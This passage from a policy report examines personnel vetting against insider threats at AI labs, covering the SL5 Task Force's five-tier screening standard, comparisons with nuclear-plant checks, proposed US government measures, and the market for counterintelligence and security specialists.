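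To share results, labs would also have to agree on exact checks. Marcus can move between plants quickly because the next plant knows which checks the last one ran. If one lab interviews applicants about foreign payments and another only searches their names online, neither can treat the other's approval as equal to its own. Flexible rules suit companies with different risks, but they make results harder to share.

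Observation by colleagues is inexpensive, and a lab could introduce it within weeks. The lab should tell staff to report specific conduct, such as requests for access that someone doesn't need or an undisclosed job with a competitor. If it just asks them to report anyone who seems suspicious, they may report Chinese colleagues for ordinary calls home. Mobley's case suggests training alone won't make people speak up. They need to believe a report will lead to a fair inquiry and won't automatically end a colleague's career.

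For the same reason, a lab should copy the right of review that nuclear plants give their staff. Someone outside the employee's management chain could re-examine the evidence while the employee works on something less sensitive. This would add little delay and catch some of the mistakes that are likely when vetting relies on name searches and foreign records.

### What would not carry over

Psychological testing is harder to justify at a lab. The nuclear test screens for signs that someone may be unstable or unreliable, which a well-trained spy may not show. Disability law also limits medical examinations, and no regulation requires a private lab to use the test. Random drug tests make sense for reactor operators, whose mistakes can be dangerous within minutes, but the tests would do little to protect model weights and might drive researchers away.

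Colleagues can also spot an insider more easily at a nuclear plant, where a saboteur usually has to go somewhere and damage something. A lab employee can copy files while appearing to do ordinary work, so the lab has to rely more on its computer logs than on its staff to detect theft.

A lab facing foreign intelligence services would therefore need safeguards that both industries leave out, including checks on foreign ties and someone trained to recognise when spies are trying to recruit its staff. A lab that copied only the nuclear checks might finish them in a month, but would know very little about whether another government had approached the applicant.

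## What vetting do AI labs do, and what would the strictest standard require?

AI labs publish more about how they restrict access to their models than about how they vet the people who have that access. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading labs agreed to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights, but each lab can decide whom to check and how. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments and promises extra security when its models reach certain levels of capability.

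The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or to do something equally effective. The code doesn't set out what a background check must include, so a lab might satisfy the requirement with little more than a search of criminal records.

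### What the labs say they do

Google describes its hiring checks in security papers for cloud customers. It verifies education and past jobs and contacts references. Where local law allows and the job calls for it, Google may also run criminal, credit, immigration and security checks. The papers describe the company in general, so they don't show whether a DeepMind researcher who works with model weights is checked more strictly than someone who sells advertising.

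OpenAI has written mostly about controlling access. In a 2024 post on its research infrastructure, it described an internal system that sends requests for sensitive resources, including model weights, to people authorised to approve them and can set permissions to expire.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to approve access to its weights. But the security standard it was announcing, part of a policy it has since rewritten, was not meant to stop insiders working for a state, or employees who could already get into the systems that handle the weights. Vetting matters most for those people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, includes insiders among the threats. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks. Such warnings can be accurate without revealing how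 the company vets anyone.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits the riskiest models to a small number of experts but doesn't explain how Meta would vet them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels but also gives no procedure for vetting individuals. Both companies may still vet these people carefully, and they have good reason to keep their methods private, because applicants who know the checks can prepare for them.

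### What reporters have found

In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened the vetting of staff and applicants because they feared Chinese espionage. A year later it reported that OpenAI was restricting knowledge of new projects to the people working on them, a practice known internally as "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and put fingerprint scanners on some office areas. Constantin reported that labs have also recruited former US intelligence staff.

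These accounts are plausible, but they come from the companies and people who know them, and none is an audit. The Alfozan case is a partial test of the claim about closed areas. If prosecutors are right, Alfozan got into a conference room that OpenAI had closed to him, although OpenAI's staff then found the device.

Outsiders disagree about how secure the labs are overall. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, the first level that treats insiders as a threat. In an undated talk, *Security*, the head of the SL5 Task Force said she thought most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4, though she said nobody had stated this publicly. Her estimate may be lower simply because the talk is older. Both estimates cover security as a whole, so a lab could match either one and still have weak personnel checks.

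### Five tiers of staff

The most detailed public plan for vetting a lab's staff is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the SL5 Task Force released in May. This first version concentrates on things that a lab has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and specialised chips, and its personnel rules cover every employee. The lab gives each position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and to the systems that secure them. It reviews these levels every year. (SL5 is a level of security for a whole system, while SenL-5 is the top tier of jobs within it.)

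The standard describes SenL-1 as basic company access and SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights, but the task force leaves the exact definitions to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework. The roles and numbers in the table are therefore a guess at how an invented lab with 5,000 employees might apply the tiers. Tomás, Jing and Anil are the invented employees from the discussion of foreign-born researchers.

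| Tier | Roles at the invented lab | Checks | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | 2,500 people in sales, recruitment and finance | "Private SF-86" questionnaire | Confidentiality; monitoring |
| SenL-2 | 1,500 product staff who use only public models, such as Tomás | Same | Same |
| SenL-3 | 700 researchers who use unreleased models, such as Jing | Same | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
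| SenL-4 | 270 engineers who run training or build the weights' defences | Also interviews with the employee and references | Also accepts two-person approval and gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | 30 weight custodians, such as Anil | Same as SenL-4 | Also follows special rules for custodians, and some restrictions after leaving |

A researcher who invents training methods but never handles the weights is hard to assign to a tier. If the lab moved everyone who knew an important method up to SenL-4, that tier might grow from 270 people to nearly 1,000.

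The "Private SF-86" is modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire, but the lab can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Lying on the government form is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to a lab usually risks only the job, so a planted agent would have less to fear from the private version. The lab also couldn't copy every question, because the government form asks about mental health and American disability law restricts what employers can ask about it.

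Monitoring gets stricter with each tier. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, the lab periodically checks employees' criminal records and audits their accounts. At SenL-5, the lab closely monitors what custodians do on the restricted systems. A team from security, legal and human resources reviews warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

The lab rescreens everyone at regular intervals, every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a problem. Even the 18-month interval is half as long as the one at nuclear plants, which repeat criminal and credit checks on their most critical staff every three years.

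At the invented lab, this comes to about 3,300 to 4,000 re-screenings a year, depending on the intervals for the middle tiers. If each takes half a working day in the lower three tiers and ten days in the top two, where the lab repeats the interviews, the lab would need 16 to 21 full-time investigators. They would spend more than half their time on 300 people. The lab could save a lot of work by re-screening sales staff less often.

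### Who can be near the weights

The tier matters most for access to a "Red Zone", a shielded area that the lab builds to US government specifications for rooms that hold intelligence material. Every computer with network access to the protected models has to be inside one. Two authorised people must be present at all times. People at SenL-5 can enter without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the lab logs what they do.

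This could require far more custodians than the lab would like. Keeping two of them in a Red Zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for illness or holidays. Three such sites would need at least 27 of the lab's 30 custodians, leaving too few to escort 270 engineers.

Jing has a similar problem if her experiments require a computer connected to a protected model. She would have to work inside a Red Zone, and at SenL-3 she would need an escort all day. The lab could promote her and hundreds of colleagues to SenL-5, but then it would have to vet many more people at the highest level, and many more people could harm it. It would do better to arrange the work so that few researchers need to enter a Red Zone.

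The two-person rule partly makes up for weak vetting. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* justifies the rule by citing the limits of private vetting against sophisticated adversaries. At least one SenL-5 custodian has to take part whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights.

Suppose each of the 30 custodians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. There is about a 3% chance that at least one is disloyal, but only about a 0.04% chance that at least two are. Assuming independence understates the risk, because a foreign service that has recruited one custodian and learns that it needs two will look for a second. The lab can make this harder by changing the pairs often.

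### Can private vetting be enough?

The task force hasn't settled whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. In its published standard, it calls such vetting "inherently limited" and says labs may need government involvement to deal with the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. It suggests this involvement could come through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers.

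*Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's working draft of the same rule, sets out two paths for vetting people who can be alone with the weights. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whether to trust them. The task force considers this the strongest assurance available, but the government would have to agree to it, and it might require a new law. The other is the five-tier system, which a lab can run by itself, though it would work much better if the government shared information. The task force calls vetting for the highest tiers "an active area of research".

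Government vetting may catch what a private check misses, because an intelligence agency may know something about an applicant that appears in no public record. A private interviewer can ask about contact with foreign officials but can't check the answer against intercepted messages. This option is currently limited, because a lab can't request a clearance for a custodian who does no classified work.

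A lab could start on the private path now and include foreign nationals, who can't normally get a US clearance. But the task force lists screening standards for non-US citizens and foreign offices among its unresolved questions. This would be a particular problem for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, because a rule that worked only for Americans in California would leave much of its research staff without an agreed check.

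A lab that runs its own vetting also has to judge people it badly wants to keep. Managers may press the security office to approve a star researcher before a product launch. The task force asks whether a lab's own certification of its buildings is worth as much as the government's, and the same doubt applies to its vetting decisions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that labs invest in Facility Security Officers who understand personnel security and how adjudicators decide clearance cases. Their expertise would help, but as lab employees they could still face pressure from managers.

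New staff may also have to wait for access, although the standard allows it provisionally during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards. For example, Anil might work beside an approved custodian until his check is finished. Nuclear plants don't allow provisional access for first-time applicants.

### Objections

The critics' most general worry is economic. Mitch and colleagues warn in their work for RAND that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and make the United States less competitive. They were writing about government rules for AI labs in general, not the SL5 tiers. The invented lab's 20 or so investigators would cost perhaps a few million dollars a year, a small expense for a leading lab. A start-up with 60 employees could find even one investigator a financial burden. For a large lab, shielded buildings, escorts and slower research would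 probably cost far more than vetting.

Researchers might object more strongly to the working conditions. Many are used to trying an idea within minutes, but the standard bans interactive coding in the "Weight Enclaves", the most protected part of the network. Code has to pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs there. The task force tries to reduce the disruption by allowing rapid experiments elsewhere on the protected network, including ones that AI models write and run themselves, as long as the code stays in a confined environment. It concedes that some of its requirements are "significant departures" from current practice but thinks bold measures are necessary at this level of security.

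That reply is more convincing about slow code than about guarded conversation. Researchers often learn over lunch, from a colleague on another project, that a method has failed. Strict separation between projects would prevent some leaks, but also some of these conversations. The standard is meant to be compatible with productive research, but nobody has yet shown how a lab would perform under the whole system.

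Staff also have reason to worry about their privacy. When Dana applies for a clearance, the law bars the lab's security officer from sharing her answers within the company. With the private form, her employer keeps the file, including her debts and the names of her relatives in Shanghai, and the lab would have to write its own rule to keep her manager from seeing it. A foreign spy who stole the files would learn who has access to the weights and how best to pressure them. Such a theft is plausible, since hackers stole the US government's own vetting files in 2015.

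The task force hasn't yet settled whether privacy law lets labs carry out the monitoring in states with strict rules. It names California's laws on personal data and background reports and an Illinois law on fingerprints and other biometric data. On human resources records, the federal guidance reprinted in the standard notes that long-running resentment and conflicts with colleagues sometimes precede insider crimes, but warns that using the records raises significant privacy concerns and advises bringing in lawyers.

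California law would also limit the duties a lab could impose on the top tier, because the state generally bars employers from preventing former staff from joining a competitor. A lab could have a custodian promise to keep its secrets after she leaves, but it probably couldn't hold her to a promise not to work for a rival for two years.

### How far the labs have to go

The labs' published practices come closest to the standard on access controls. Anthropic has described two-person approval for access to its weights, and OpenAI reportedly separates projects and closes off office areas. The practices differ most from the standard on screening staff. The standard requires a detailed questionnaire for everyone, interviews for the top two tiers, reports of foreign contacts, and repeat screening within 18 months. Some labs may already do parts of this without publishing it.

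The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which it says requires starting now. Its project has involved more than 50 participants. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, puts the number of specialists at over 100 and gives the target as 2028. It says the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with labs.

Private vetting could fit that timetable for a small group of custodians. If each first check takes an investigator ten working days, two investigators would need about eight months to check 30 people. Checking all 300 people in the top two tiers would take them more than six years, so the lab would need about a dozen investigators to finish in a little over a year. The government path has no comparable estimate, because the lab would first need officials to agree to a partnership and might have to wait for Congress to pass a law.

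## What has been proposed for governments to do?

An AI lab can put its commercial staff through a government check only if the government offers one, and by early December 2026 nobody had announced a working scheme. Officials, senators and researchers in the United States have proposed ways to help labs vet their staff or require them to. The proposals range from voluntary help to keeping foreign employees away from the most advanced models.

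### Help for labs that want it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about getting the military and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. One clause, on the security of AI companies, gave the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, but may also be limited to shared threat intelligence or joint security tests.

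The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no public account of any help with vetting seems to have appeared in the two months since. This is only weak evidence that no help has been given, because an agency that checked names for a lab would have good reason to keep it secret. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of a new process involving the White House and AI companies were confidential.

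The best argument for this kind of help is that intelligence agencies hold files that screening firms can't see. Just Security suggests that the government withhold sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. The lab would then have no counterintelligence report to hand over, which would ease the problem Lyons raised about California's background-report law.

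A search of existing files for 30 weight custodians might take days. Full investigations of them would probably wait in the same queue as everyone else's, and the memorandum provides no new money for investigators.

The main objection is that voluntary help may not stay voluntary. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring asks whether joining a planned reserve of private AI experts, another part of the memorandum, will become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon. A lab that wants military contracts could feel the same pressure to accept help with vetting.

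In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". EPIC was writing about how agencies use AI, but vetting raises a privacy problem too, because agencies would examine the debts and family ties of people who don't work for them.

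Congress has so far preferred advice to requirements. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the NSA director to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Legis1. In June 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed adding guidance on vetting. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains his proposal, would have the Pentagon identify which jobs at its AI contractors need more security, but contractors would not have to follow the advice. Such guidance wouldn't speed up any check by itself, but if labs adopted the same list of sensitive jobs, they would find it easier to accept one another's checks, as nuclear plants do.

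### Making Pentagon suppliers report their vetting

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill would apply to companies that have or want Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

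These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon when they bid how they vet staff, control access and guard model weights, and confirm it at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage, and report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The defence secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

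Senator Gillibrand had proposed something similar in June. A draft from her office (Gillibrand, 2026) would require reports when foreign adversaries try to get at a model through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations".

Banks argued for more disclosure in a letter to the defence secretary and the White House budget director on 7 October. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* (2026), he said insider threats at AI companies were becoming a direct risk to military operations. He asked the Pentagon to find out what the labs do about these threats and where the gaps are. His example was Linwei Ding's January conviction for economic espionage, which a judge had thrown out in August.

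S. 5601 would help with the problem of the Pentagon buying AI models without knowing who could alter them. The bill would require suppliers to describe their vetting but would not set a minimum standard, so a lab that does little more than search criminal records could comply by saying so every 90 days. The Pentagon would also hold a collection of the labs' vetting methods, which a foreign intelligence service would very much like to read. The bill would not cover labs that avoid large military contracts.

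The bill would only add paperwork for the security office, without creating a queue for applicants. It was before the Senate Armed Services Committee in October, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed in January, the regulations wouldn't be due until July 2027.

A similar requirement could become law sooner through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes reporting rules for AI contractors that Banks worked on for that bill. From January, Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that shared interest in some areas could still produce laws, but says their scope and timing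 are uncertain.

Congress may find it harder to get answers by asking. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring report that contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked a lab what vetting help it had received from the NSA, the White House could tell the lab to withhold part of the answer.

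### Changing the law for a few jobs

Congress could also make it easier for labs to do their own vetting. Just Security proposes a narrow federal law that would override California's ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies. Nevo likewise thinks better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Congress could also follow that precedent by letting labs send the fingerprints of people in these jobs to the FBI.

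These changes would shorten the wait a little. A fingerprint search can replace several searches by name, and a lab could run monthly record checks on one consent form, whereas it probably needs a new form for each check now. The changes would also help labs that neither have nor want government contracts.

The exemption, however, would remove some of applicants' protection against mistakes. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require a lab to give an applicant the report before rejecting them because of it, so a planted applicant who was found out would learn what had exposed them. Congress would have to change the federal act too to prevent this, and then an honest applicant rejected because of a mistake might never discover it.

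One compromise is to give the person a summary of the findings that leaves out the sources. Federal law already allows this when an outside firm investigates an employee for misconduct.

The effect would depend largely on which jobs Congress chose. At the hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, 30 people can move the weights, but 1,000 use unreleased models or have more sensitive jobs. Labs would have an incentive to argue for including all 1,000, because that would free them from more paperwork.

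According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. This would require no vetting, so it would avoid vetting delays. The penalties might deter an angry engineer, but would probably have less effect on an agent whose government has promised to get him out of the country.

### Government investigation of commercial staff

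The most ambitious plans have the government take part in the vetting. Nevo proposes a national sprint towards SL5, led from the White House over two to three years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for cyber defence, would work with DCSA to develop screening for AI staff who have access to sensitive systems. He doesn't specify whether government investigators or the labs would do the screening. He also wants faster clearances for key people at the labs, so that agencies can use classified intelligence to warn them about specific threats.

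Nevo argues for government involvement on economic grounds. A lab bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security by itself may fall behind competitors that don't. A programme that covered every leading lab would remove that disadvantage. Government investigation would also give labs the kind of assurance the SL5 Task Force considers strongest.

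DCSA could probably handle the investigations if each lab submitted only a short list of people. Five labs with 300 people each in their top two tiers would add 1,500 cases, about 1% of a year's Top Secret investigations. But each person might still wait about eight months, as company staff do now. An agency can put lab staff at the front of the queue, which would slightly delay everyone behind them.

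DCSA hopes that AI will shorten the wait for clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The "hours" in the headline can't describe whole cases, because he was writing in June, and Top Secret investigations that quarter took 82 days on average, not counting adjudication.

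The strongest objection is that officials would be deciding who may work on a private company's product, whereas clearances apply only to people who handle the government's own secrets. Officials could also unintentionally create a citizenship requirement by reusing the clearance rules, which exclude nearly all non-citizens. A lab would then have to wait for investigations and also replace everyone who wasn't eligible for one.

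*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access. A lab can introduce such controls without any help, so it isn't obvious that investigation should come first.

Nevo also proposes SL5 data centres that the government would own and run with companies, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. Only vetted people who needed to be there could enter. Officials would have a more familiar reason to investigate lab staff, because the staff would be working on a government site. The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would start with small prototypes, so they would not help a lab that needs protection next year.

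### Barring foreign employees

A simpler option is to bar foreign employees from the most advanced models. Trump administration officials considered this in 2026, but industry objections kept it out of the June executive order. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic later that month revived labs' fears of a crackdown on foreign staff.

A ban would take effect almost at once and would cover staff whose families a foreign government could threaten. But labs would lose people immediately and have to recruit and vet replacements. If a fifth of the invented lab's 700 researchers who use unreleased models were on work visas, the ban would stop 140 people from doing their jobs on the first day. Just Security argues that such a policy would push leading researchers towards foreign competitors.

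Whom a ban covers also depends on its wording. A ban on "foreign persons" (the term in the Commerce Department's letter) would not have affected Linwei Ding while he was copying files, or Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, because both had green cards. A ban on "foreign nationals" would have covered them and every other employee who had settled in the United States but wasn't yet a citizen.

According to Fox, Banks is worried about Chinese nationals in American labs too, but the rules he describes there require companies to report threats and don't exclude anyone by nationality.

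### What would happen to Anil and Jing

Anil, the US citizen who maintains the weight servers, owes $200,000 and advises a company in Dubai. Jing, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, uses unreleased models. Each proposal would treat them differently.

| Proposal | Anil | Jing | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | An agency might warn the lab about the Dubai company | The same, if the lab submits her name | Ask the lab to reconsider; the memorandum gives them no right to sue |
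| Disclosure | No direct effect unless the lab suspects a breach | No direct effect unless the lab suspects a breach | Nothing to appeal |
| Exemption from state law | The lab might keep a report on him that he never sees | The same, if her job is on the list | See the report if the lab plans to act against them because of it |
| Government investigation | Officials could refuse him because of the debt | Probably ineligible under the present clearance rules | Get reasons and contest them, if the scheme copies clearances |
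| Ban on foreign persons | Unaffected | Loses access to the models | Get a green card, which can take many years |

Voluntary help could leave Anil with the fewest rights, even though it looks like the gentlest option. An agency might advise the lab against him without saying why. The lab couldn't tell whether the advice was based on the debt, the Dubai company or a mistake, but few managers would ignore it. If he applied for a clearance instead, he would at least get a statement of reasons.

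The lab would also be taking a legal risk. Anil was born in India and could claim that the lab moved him because of his national origin. Title VII's national security exception covers only requirements, and a recommendation that the lab is free to reject may not count as one.

None of the proposals specifies whether someone who fails vetting should lose their job or only their access. A lab that checks only 30 custodians can move anyone who fails to other work at the same pay, but if the check covered everyone who used unreleased models, there might be no suitable work to move them to.

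### Leverage over the labs

The more a lab depends on officials to approve its staff, the more it has to lose in a dispute with them. Anthropic has already had such a dispute, over its objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon cut ties with the company and named it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using its products.

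Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to reconsider the label. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar agencies from retaliating against technology companies that limit how customers use their products, but it failed along party lines.

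The memorandum that offers help with vetting also directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see this provision as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

If a lab in a similar dispute needed government approval for each of its 30 custodians, officials could hold it up without refusing anyone by leaving the files in the queue. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary delay. There is no public evidence that any administration has used vetting this way against an AI company.

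The government has other ways to hurt a lab, as the June export letter showed, so control over vetting might not add much to its power. The government also needs the labs. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year for contracts that agencies can't do without, and Breaking Defense reported that the NSA apparently had such a need.

A lab can depend less on the government by treating its answer as extra information. The lab would run its own checks, give people access when they pass, and reconsider if an agency later raised a concern. If officials stopped answering, the lab would lose a useful warning but could still approve people to work on its servers. This may not be enough at SL5, because private vetting is limited.

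## How scarce are security specialists, and what slows hiring them?

A lab that vets its own staff and controls its own systems needs security specialists, and some kinds are harder to find than others. In 2026 American employers advertised about a quarter fewer security jobs than a year earlier, yet AI companies were paying counterintelligence staff as much as $500,000 a year.

### The jobs a lab has to fill

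Most protection against insiders is engineering work. Security engineers decide which accounts can reach the weights, build the systems that enforce those decisions, and make sure that copying a file always leaves a record. Insider-risk analysts read those records. If an engineer downloads 4,000 files the week before a holiday, an analyst has to find out whether she is about to resign or is backing up her laptop.

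Counterintelligence officers consider which employees a foreign service would target and how it would approach them, and they teach staff to recognise such approaches. Vetting investigators interview applicants and check their histories.

One person may do several of these jobs, especially at a small lab. At Anthropic, a single team responds to both outside attacks and insider threats, according to *Team Pillars*, which appears to be the company's guide for security applicants.

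The table is a rough guide to where a lab might find each kind of specialist.

| Specialist | Where people usually learn the job | Could the lab's own engineers do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Cloud providers and large software companies | Much of it, almost at once |
| Insider-risk analyst | Banks, defence contractors, large technology firms | The data analysis, but not the investigation of a colleague |
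| Counterintelligence officer | Intelligence and security services | No |
| Vetting investigator | Government vetting and the firms that do it under contract | No, but people with interviewing experience can learn it |

Vetting investigators are probably the least scarce of the specialists labs bring in from outside. A lab with 5,000 employees might need about 20, and in 2024 the US government had more than 500 contract investigators in its hiring pipeline. Investigators who can read Chinese or Persian records are harder to find.

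### Where people learn to counter a foreign state

Few employers give their security staff experience defending against a foreign intelligence service. Shops and hospitals deal with criminals who want money quickly, and their security staff may never knowingly meet an attacker willing to wait three years. Intelligence agencies face such attackers every day, as do a few large companies such as Google, which disclosed in 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property.

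AI labs have therefore recruited from governments. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff.

Labs also compete with companies in other industries. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, is advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience, according to The Straits Times. Higher pay can't increase the number of people who have that much experience today, because they all had to start by 2016.

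Much of security specialists' past work is also secret. Unlike an engineer, who can show a lab the systems she has built, a former intelligence officer may be unable to describe his best case, and his old colleagues may be unable to confirm it. A lab that has never employed anyone like him will find it hard to tell whether his confidence reflects skill.

Cuts at US agencies may have made more security specialists available to hire. There seems to be no published count of how many federal staff with counterintelligence experience lost their jobs in 2025, or how many went to AI companies. The cuts also gave foreign recruiters an opportunity. Al Bayan's *شبكة صينية سرية تسعى لاستقطاب موظفين أمريكيين مفصولين*, an Arabic version of a March 2025 Reuters report, describes a network of consulting and recruitment firms, run by a secretive Chinese technology company, that was trying to recruit recently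 dismissed US officials. Max Lesser, the analyst who discovered the network, said the wider network also targeted AI researchers.

Reuters couldn't establish whether the firms had links to the Chinese government or had hired anyone. A lab that interviews a laid-off intelligence officer should still ask who else has offered them work since they left. In the longer term, the cuts could also reduce the supply of security specialists, because agencies that employ fewer junior officers will train fewer senior ones.

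### What the hiring counts measure

The best-known figures on this hiring come from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives the numbers Reuters compiled from that data. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

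Companies like Revelio generally collect public professional profiles and job advertisements, then use software to sort the job titles into categories. Neither Ma nor The Straits Times explains which titles Revelio counted as counterintelligence. The count might include analysts who track foreign hackers but have never investigated an employee, and it might miss former spies who keep their new jobs off the internet.

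Some of the growth could also come from new job titles. Revelio told Reuters that AI companies have begun to advertise such roles more explicitly in the last couple of years, so a person who joined as a "security investigator" in 2024 might have a counterintelligence title today. The counts include hires but not departures, so they don't show the size of either team.

Even so, the rise is too large to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI together hired 23 people in 2025 and 55 in less than eleven months of 2026. These numbers are still small, but a lab doesn't need thousands of counterintelligence officers. If only a few hundred people have the right background and want to leave government, 55 hires is a lot relative to the supply.

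Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". Kathy Lavinder, a specialist recruiter, said top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards, and that the pay reflects how scarce the talent is. Both profit from this demand, but the salaries support their claim that talent is scarce.

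### Does the world lack millions of security workers?

Discussions of security hiring often cite a much larger number, the worldwide "workforce gap". ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals, published an estimate of this gap for several years. In 2024 it put the gap at 4.8 million people and the existing workforce at 5.5 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. The profession would have had to grow by 87% to close the gap.

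ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that ISC2 asked people in the field how many security staff their organisations needed to protect themselves properly, then compared the answers with the number working. The resulting gap measures what security staff think they need. If a hospital's head of security has ten people and thinks the hospital needs 18, that adds eight to the gap, even if the hospital can afford only one more and hasn't advertised the job.

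The 4.8 million figure is not a count of vacancies. Respondents to the 2024 survey blamed their shortages on lack of money more often than lack of talent, as Security Management noted. An employer short of money could find candidates but couldn't afford to hire them.

ISC2 published no estimate in 2025. It said respondents to its survey of 16,029 people now cared more about missing skills than missing people. MeriTalk reports that 59% of respondents described critical or significant skills shortages on their teams. A third said they didn't have enough security staff and 29% said they couldn't afford people with the right skills, according to Verdict's *Filling in the cybersecurity resource gap with AI*. But 55% thought they had the right staff for the next two to three years. Budgets were still tight but had stopped getting worse, with 36% reporting cuts and 24% reporting layoffs, each one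 percentage point lower than the year before (ISC2, 2025).

Helen Patton, a former security chief at Cisco, told the SANS Institute (2025) that in her view "we don't actually have a talent shortage in cybersecurity". In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organisations said their bigger problem was not having the right staff, while 40% said it was not having enough staff. A year earlier, the two answers were four percentage points apart.

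SANS sells security training, so it benefits when employers conclude that their staff need more of it. ISC2 sells certificates and had a similar interest in a large gap. The fall in job advertisements is harder to attribute to self-interest, because CyberSN, the recruitment firm that counted them, would presumably prefer a busy market. It found 235,786 American postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) warns that it counts postings rather than people, and a company can fill a job without advertising it.

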